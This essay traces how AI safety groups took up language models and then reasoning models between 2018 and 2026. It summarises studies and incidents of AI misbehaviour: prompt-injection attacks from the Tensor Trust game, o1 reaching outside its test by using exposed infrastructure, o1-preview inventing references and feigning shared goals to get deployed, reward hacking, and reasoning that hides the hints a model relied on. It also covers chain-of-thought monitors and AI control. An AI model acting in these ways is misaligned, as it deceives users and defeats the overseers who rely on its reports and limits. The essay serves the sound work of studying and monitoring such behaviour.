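CHAI's first large project on language models was Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023. Each player protects a bank account by writing instructions that tell a language model to grant access only to someone with the right password. Other players then try to trick the model into granting them access. Players wrote more than 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defences, and the attacks gave researchers a collection of tricks for making a model ignore its instructions.

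Sam Toyer, who led the project, had worked in 2020 on programs that learn by imitation in simulated worlds. His co-author Justin Svegliato had joined CHAI to work on autonomous systems that operate for long periods in the open world. The two are among the few clear cases of safety researchers who took up language models without changing employer. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 through its paid service, so a university could afford the experiment.

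Other projects brought CHAI's older ideas to the new systems. In 2024 Leon Lang, Scott Emmons, Russell and others studied what happens to RLHF when the people giving feedback see only part of what an AI did. They proved that RLHF can then teach the AI to hide its failures. An assistant that installs software, for example, may learn to suppress error messages because people rate a clean log more highly. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues presented assistance games as an alternative to RLHF for training assistants. But they tested the method without language, in the block-building game Minecraft, where the assistant helps a person build a house without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible structures the person has in mind.

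CHAI's reports list where ten departing students and postdocs went. Six went to universities, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on the off-switch problem and moved to MIT. Shah and Michael Dennis went to DeepMind, one went to the self-driving-car company Cruise, and Gleave went to FAR AI. Shah's team and FAR AI both did some work on language models. Dragan became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024. People trained on assistance games could evidently work on language models once they had a reason to, so a lack of ability does not explain why CHAI moved late.

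There is no comparable count for later years, because the website that carries CHAI's *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025) lists no annual report after the one for 2022 to 2023. CHAI's first paper on language models dates from 2020 or 2022, depending on whether Hendrycks and Steinhardt count, but it is unclear when language models became most of its output, if they ever did.

Russell has become gloomier. In autumn 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

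### MIRI: did it doubt scaling or despair of alignment?

MIRI's leaders had feared something like that for years. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then its executive director, described research that MIRI had begun in 2017 and would mostly keep private. Some of that research sought an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments by which neural networks learn. MIRI wanted a foundation that people could understand from the start. The project makes more sense if MIRI feared that deep learning would work than if it expected deep learning to fizzle out.

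In December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, MIRI announced that this research had gone worse than it had hoped and that it was scaling the work back and considering what to do next. Its theorists no longer had a promising main project to give up if they retrained, and a much better language model had just appeared. If a lack of free time had been the main obstacle, MIRI should have moved to language models then.

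A year later MIRI published a long series of dialogues between Yudkowsky and other researchers, including Ngo, Christiano and Shah. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to do something very difficult, such as inventing technology that would prevent others from building dangerous AI, must be good at finding plans that work, and that it would therefore also find plans that involve deceiving people or stopping them from switching it off. Ngo thought an AI might be able to do useful intellectual work, perhaps on alignment itself, without pursuing large goals in the world. If he is right, experiments on today's models are worth doing, but on Yudkowsky's view, tests on models too weak to be dangerous can't show whether a safety method will hold for stronger ones.

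The dialogues also led Yudkowsky and Christiano to forecast whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16 percent chance, and Christiano, who had run OpenAI's Reflection team, gave it 8 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One forecast proves little, and Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps in general, which is not the same as believing in scaling. In another part of the series he ridiculed attempts to predict AGI from the amount of computing power available, because a new idea can change how much AGI requires. He didn't hold the strong scaling hypothesis, but he was no more sceptical about rapid progress than the people who had moved to language models in 2018.

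In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of his reasons for despair. One was that training a system on an objective doesn't ensure that the system will pursue it. For example, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. He also argued that nobody knew how to give a network a particular goal or verify that the network had it. Russell makes a similar complaint about language models, but he has a theory of what to build instead, while MIRI had just given up on finding one.

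Despair about aligning scaled-up networks can outweigh belief in scaling. Suppose a researcher is 90 percent sure that AGI will come from such networks, but thinks work on aligning them has only a 1 percent chance of mattering if it does. Theory has a 20 percent chance of mattering in the remaining cases. Work on language models then has a 0.9 percent chance of mattering overall (0.9 × 0.01), and theory has a 2 percent chance (0.1 × 0.2). The researcher should switch to language models only if their confidence in scaling rises above about 95 percent. At that point each option has only about a 1 percent chance of mattering, and persuading people not to build AGI may well look better than either.

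MIRI did try one project with language models. In November 2021 it announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which sought records of fantasy adventure games in which the person running the game also wrote down the thoughts behind each step of the story. It offered $200,000 in prizes for the first ten records and another $1 million for anyone who could produce them in bulk. MIRI hoped that a language model trained on these records would write out its thoughts before each step, so that people could read them and perhaps change the story by changing the thoughts. It presented this as a hypothesis worth testing, since the thoughts a model writes down might have little to do with how it produces the story.

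MIRI had money for language models, and its idea for using them came about two months before Google researchers popularised the term "chain of thought". But it did not build a standing team around the project. Some of its people moved to language models by leaving MIRI. Shlegeris helped to found Redwood. Evan Hubinger, who had studied how trained networks might acquire goals of their own, went to Anthropic and began testing such ideas on language models. Both had worked at MIRI among people who thought the problem was close to hopeless, then ran experiments at organisations that thought them worthwhile.

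MIRI itself took the third option. In January 2024 it announced that its priorities were now policy and public communication, with research third, and that it wanted governments to agree to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

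## 2024 to 2026: who moved first to reasoning models and agents

By 2024 almost every safety group that ran experiments was running them on language models. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Safety groups had moved to language models one by one over about five years, but they took up reasoning models within about a year because they already had most of the skills and hardly anyone had to give up another subject. The remaining gaps in timing had a lot to do with who had access to the new models, the text of their reasoning and their training runs.

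### How a model learns to reason at length

People already knew that a language model does better on hard problems when asked to work step by step. A model prompted this way imitates the explanations that people write. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason well. OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version a few months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

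DeepSeek started with problems whose answers a program can check. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, the reward came from simple rules, such as whether the answer matched the known one or whether the code ran correctly. At this stage nobody compared outputs, as people do in RLHF. The model tried each problem several times, and DeepSeek scored each attempt against the others:

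A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts are right and earn 1, and the other six earn 0, then A is about 1.73 for the right attempts and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training makes an attempt's text more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. That text includes the reasoning, which nobody has judged, so a line of thought becomes more common if it tends to lead to right answers, regardless of its content.

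OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, an ordinary language model. Its accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. These results are awkward for both sides of the argument about scaling, because more compute still improved ability, but much of the gain came from a new way of training rather than a bigger language model.

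Reasoning models can also work as agents. The model writes a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues. When the reward depends on the outcome of the whole task, training is much like the reinforcement learning that safety researchers knew in 2017, and some of the problems they worked on then have returned.

OpenAI (2024) described a hacking exercise in the document it published with o1. A version of the model without its final safety training had to find a piece of text hidden on another computer, but a bug kept that computer from starting. The model searched the network and found that the testers had accidentally left the controls for their test machines exposed. It used them to start a new copy of the broken computer, set up to print the text. OpenAI considered this harmless, but pointed out that the model had responded to an impossible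 goal by acquiring more resources. Agents in DeepMind's gridworlds had also earned rewards in ways their designers did not want.

### Why readable reasoning may not last

Unlike the old agents, the new ones produce some reasoning that people can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explained why this might be useful. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so on a task that requires more consecutive steps than its layers allow, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Because it learned from human writing, people can usually understand what it writes. So a monitor, a program that reads the reasoning, might detect a harmful plan before the model acts on it. On easier tasks the model doesn't need to write anything down, though it may do so out of habit.

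The reward does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. DeepSeek's first attempt, R1-Zero, learned from rewards alone, and its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses R1-Zero to illustrate how rewards for outcomes can degrade written reasoning. DeepSeek fixed the problem by training the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then rewarding it for sticking to one language.

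Korbak and colleagues listed other ways to lose readable reasoning. A company might train the reasoning to be shorter or to look inoffensive, or adopt an architecture that reasons in numbers instead of words. These are decisions about how to make models more capable, so a safety team that wants to influence them has to be on good terms with a capability team.

### OpenAI and the groups it invited

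OpenAI published its first safety work on a reasoning model, o1-preview, on the day it released the model. Its staff used GPT-4o to check 102,443 of o1-preview's chains of thought, along with the answers, for deception. GPT-4o flagged 0.79 percent of them. In about half of those, or 0.38 percent of the total, the reasoning suggested that o1-preview knew its answer was wrong. Usually it had invented references. When a user asked for more sources on brownies, for example, the model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't look up web addresses, then made some up.

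The monitor, which OpenAI called rudimentary, was right 92 percent of the time on a small test set. If it had wrongly flagged 8 percent of the harmless answers in the main experiment, it would have flagged about 8,000 of them, but it flagged only 811 answers. Its errors on the test set therefore either were mostly missed deceptions or came from unusually hard cases. If they were missed deceptions, the 0.79 percent figure is an underestimate.

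OpenAI also used o1-preview's reasoning to make the model safer, by training it to think about the company's rules before answering. On a difficult set of harmful requests, o1-preview responded safely 93 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4o. By o1's full release in December 2024, OpenAI was calling this method deliberative alignment.

Two independent groups tested the o1 models before their public release. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and a near-final version on 3 September, and stopped testing on 9 September. Its agents did no better with o1 than with the best public model, but METR could not confidently say how capable o1 was, because small changes to the setup had greatly improved results. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, gave the model a goal and let it discover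 that its developers wanted something else. Sometimes o1-preview pretended to share the developers' goal during testing, with the stated aim of being deployed. Apollo had strongly nudged the model towards its original goal, so the result is better evidence of what o1-preview could do than of what it would normally do.

So METR and Apollo started at least as early as any laboratory except OpenAI, without training any models. This favours closeness over engineering as the explanation, though they needed an invitation from OpenAI. Both groups also existed to test the newest models, so they had no reason to stay with older ones.

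### What the studies of 2025 found

Companies ran the larger studies of how accurately models explain how they reached their answers, but James Chua and Owain Evans compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in January 2025. Evans had by then moved from Oxford to Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley.

In March, Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI published a study of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the way it earns its reward. They used another language model to read the reasoning of a model in training. When a model cheated, its reasoning often included plain statements of intent, such as "Let's hack", and reading the reasoning could catch more misbehaviour than watching only the actions. They also warned that if developers penalise a model for revealing in its reasoning that it cheats, it may learn to cheat without revealing it.

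Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic published less encouraging results that spring. According to *Lie to Me* (Young 2026), they added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggested answer from the user or an answer apparently leaked from the grading program. If a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so brevity does not explain the omissions. More reinforcement learning at first made models mention hints slightly more often, but then stopped helping. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it learned to exploit them but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

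The OpenAI and Anthropic results can be reconciled, because a model can follow a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything about it, whereas a long programming task requires it to plan in writing. Korbak and colleagues objected that tests like Anthropic's don't separate what a model has to write from what it tends to write. Their objection supports monitoring only for harmful actions that require hard thinking, and they admitted that some dangerous actions might not require it.

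Other researchers soon found that the percentages vary a lot, so Anthropic's 25 percent describes only one model on one test. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. Young repeated Anthropic's test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. How often they mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Three ways of classifying the same answers also gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

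The joint paper by Korbak and colleagues followed in July 2025. They reported no new experiment, but asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. Of the 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, six at the UK government's AI Security Institute and five at Anthropic. Only two listed a university. The authors included Irving, Shah, Evans, Hendrycks and Shlegeris, who had taken up language models at very different times.

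| Group | First substantial safety work on reasoning models | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2024 | Its own models, raw reasoning and training runs |
| METR and Apollo Research | August to September 2024 | OpenAI's models before release |
| Truthful AI | January 2025 | Models that show their reasoning |
| Anthropic | Spring 2025 | Its own models and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Google DeepMind | By July 2025 | Its own models |
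| University researchers | 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and other downloadable models |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as work on reasoning models or agents. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers tested whether ordinary Claude models depend on their written reasoning, by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. They then studied the same question in Claude 3.7 Sonnet within months of its release. In January 2025, DeepMind published MONA, a way to train agents without rewarding multi-step tricks that an overseer might miss. If MONA counts, DeepMind's date is six months earlier.

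### What outsiders could get

OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons. It also wanted to leave the raw reasoning untrained so that a monitor could rely on it, and didn't want to show users text that hadn't been trained to be acceptable. This safety argument is reasonable, but withholding the raw reasoning also prevented outsiders with ordinary accounts from checking it, as OpenAI's staff had done 102,443 times.

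DeepSeek removed much of this obstacle in January 2025 by releasing R1 for anyone to download, with its reasoning visible. Outside studies followed within months, as the engineering explanation predicts. Unlike GPT-2 in 2019, R1 was a strong model, and many more people were ready to study it. Young, who works partly in a business school in Las Vegas, ran 41,832 tests through an online service offering many companies' models.

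To see how training changes a model's reasoning, researchers have to run the reinforcement learning themselves, as the teams at OpenAI and Anthropic did, because reading the finished model's reasoning can't show this. Outsiders can do it with smaller or downloadable models, but it takes longer and costs more. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, October 2026) reported training open models so that their reasoning reveals more about what they go on to do. Usman Anwar, of the University of Cambridge, did the work at Qualcomm, a chip company.

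Unreleased models remain the hardest to get access to. METR's two weeks with o1 depended entirely on OpenAI's schedule. Irving, who left DeepMind for the AI Security Institute and then co-founded the research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that his group may not be able to see parts of the companies' systems. He plans to rely on theory and on small experiments that reproduce a problem he expects in much stronger systems.

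When Irving was at OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the background material. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw, so the judge heard a plausible case and no specific objection. Irving says the problem is easy to describe mathematically and that nobody has a good solution, though DeepMind has since published a partial one. Finding the problem didn't require a reasoning model, and current ones wouldn't have helped much. Irving says that eight years after he proposed debate, models still lose accuracy after a couple of turns.

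### DeepMind and the problem of implementation

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that DeepMind decided to prioritize monitoring experiments "a couple of years ago", or about 2024. They thought monitoring might soon be necessary in practice. They recall that most people they heard from at the time considered chains of thought unfaithful and therefore useless, while they expected this to be true mainly of easy tasks. They also credit their team with helping to change the prevailing view in the field.

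This is a recollection by people who have an interest in having been right. The published record starts later, with the joint paper and an experiment in July 2025. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) followed in October and proposes having a language model rate whether reasoning is understandable and complete. If the recollection is accurate, DeepMind's safety team started at about the same time as OpenAI released o1 and took roughly a year to publish.

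DeepMind's interpretability researchers also changed direction. In August 2024 they were focusing on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people may recognise. They tried these on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of their effort elsewhere. One of their aims now is to prepare for models whose reasoning people can't read.

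The more telling change concerns Gemini, DeepMind's main language model. Shah and Farquhar write that their team used to avoid working on Gemini's current problems because the work took a lot of effort and the problems seemed a poor guide to future risks. They now think that current models probably resemble the first ones that will substantially speed up AI research, so progress on aligning Gemini has a good chance of carrying over to those models. They changed their minds about whether safety work on current models is useful, but their opinion of scaling may not have changed at all.

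In December 2025 Shah told Wiblin that his team's bottleneck had become implementation rather than ideas. Gemini has to follow instructions, run fast, work in many languages and meet perhaps a hundred other requirements, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make it worse at any of these. So the team increasingly wanted people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it". This meant more software engineering and less machine-learning research than a year or two earlier.

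By 2025 plenty of people could fine-tune a model, but only Google's own staff could put a safety method into Gemini, so an outside group could have an idea early and still depend on insiders to use it. Asked which outside research had helped DeepMind most, Shah named Redwood's work on AI control, the study of how to use a capable model safely even if it might be working against its users. Redwood published its first paper on this in December 2023, nine months before o1, using ordinary language models. It could start early because its research question was about future models that people couldn't trust, but could be studied with existing ones. Neither engineering nor closeness to an AI company explains the early start, since Redwood had no model of its own and no early access to anyone's reasoning models.

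### Studying scaled models without believing in scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people (AAAI, 2025). Of these, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research; about 20 percent were students. According to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, 76 percent thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question was not limited to language models.

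The 76 percent may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer. Only 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The sample also has a disproportionate number of people from universities, who have less compute and perhaps less reason to put their hopes in it. Reasoning models had been public for only six months when the report came out, and models have improved a lot since then.

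Other answers in the report suggest strong doubts about scaling. Nearly 62 percent of those who answered the reasoning questions thought symbolic techniques, the explicit rules and logic of older AI, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons like a person. The 2022 survey of language researchers had found similar doubts, and Russell still had them in 2026. Yet 67.5 percent of those who answered AAAI's questions on ethics and safety said the subject was relevant to their own research, though people who care about safety were presumably more likely to answer.

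In 2018, a researcher needed some faith in scaling to see a point in studying GPT-1. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people used language models and companies were giving the models tools, which was reason enough to study them. Shah and Farquhar's case for working on Gemini requires only that the next important systems resemble it. Korbak and colleagues' case for monitoring holds as long as models reason in readable text, and might weaken if larger models could do more without writing out their reasoning. Shah expects monitoring to remain useful for about four or five years, while many others expect only one or two.

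People who agree about scaling can also disagree about what follows from it. Irving recalls that when he and Amodei argued about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, Amodei thought a model trained to behave well would keep behaving well when scaled up. Irving also favoured scaling language models, but he doubted that the good behaviour would survive the step to superhuman ability. His experience with Sparrow, a chatbot at DeepMind, did not reassure him. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it had become fairly good at that. When they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.
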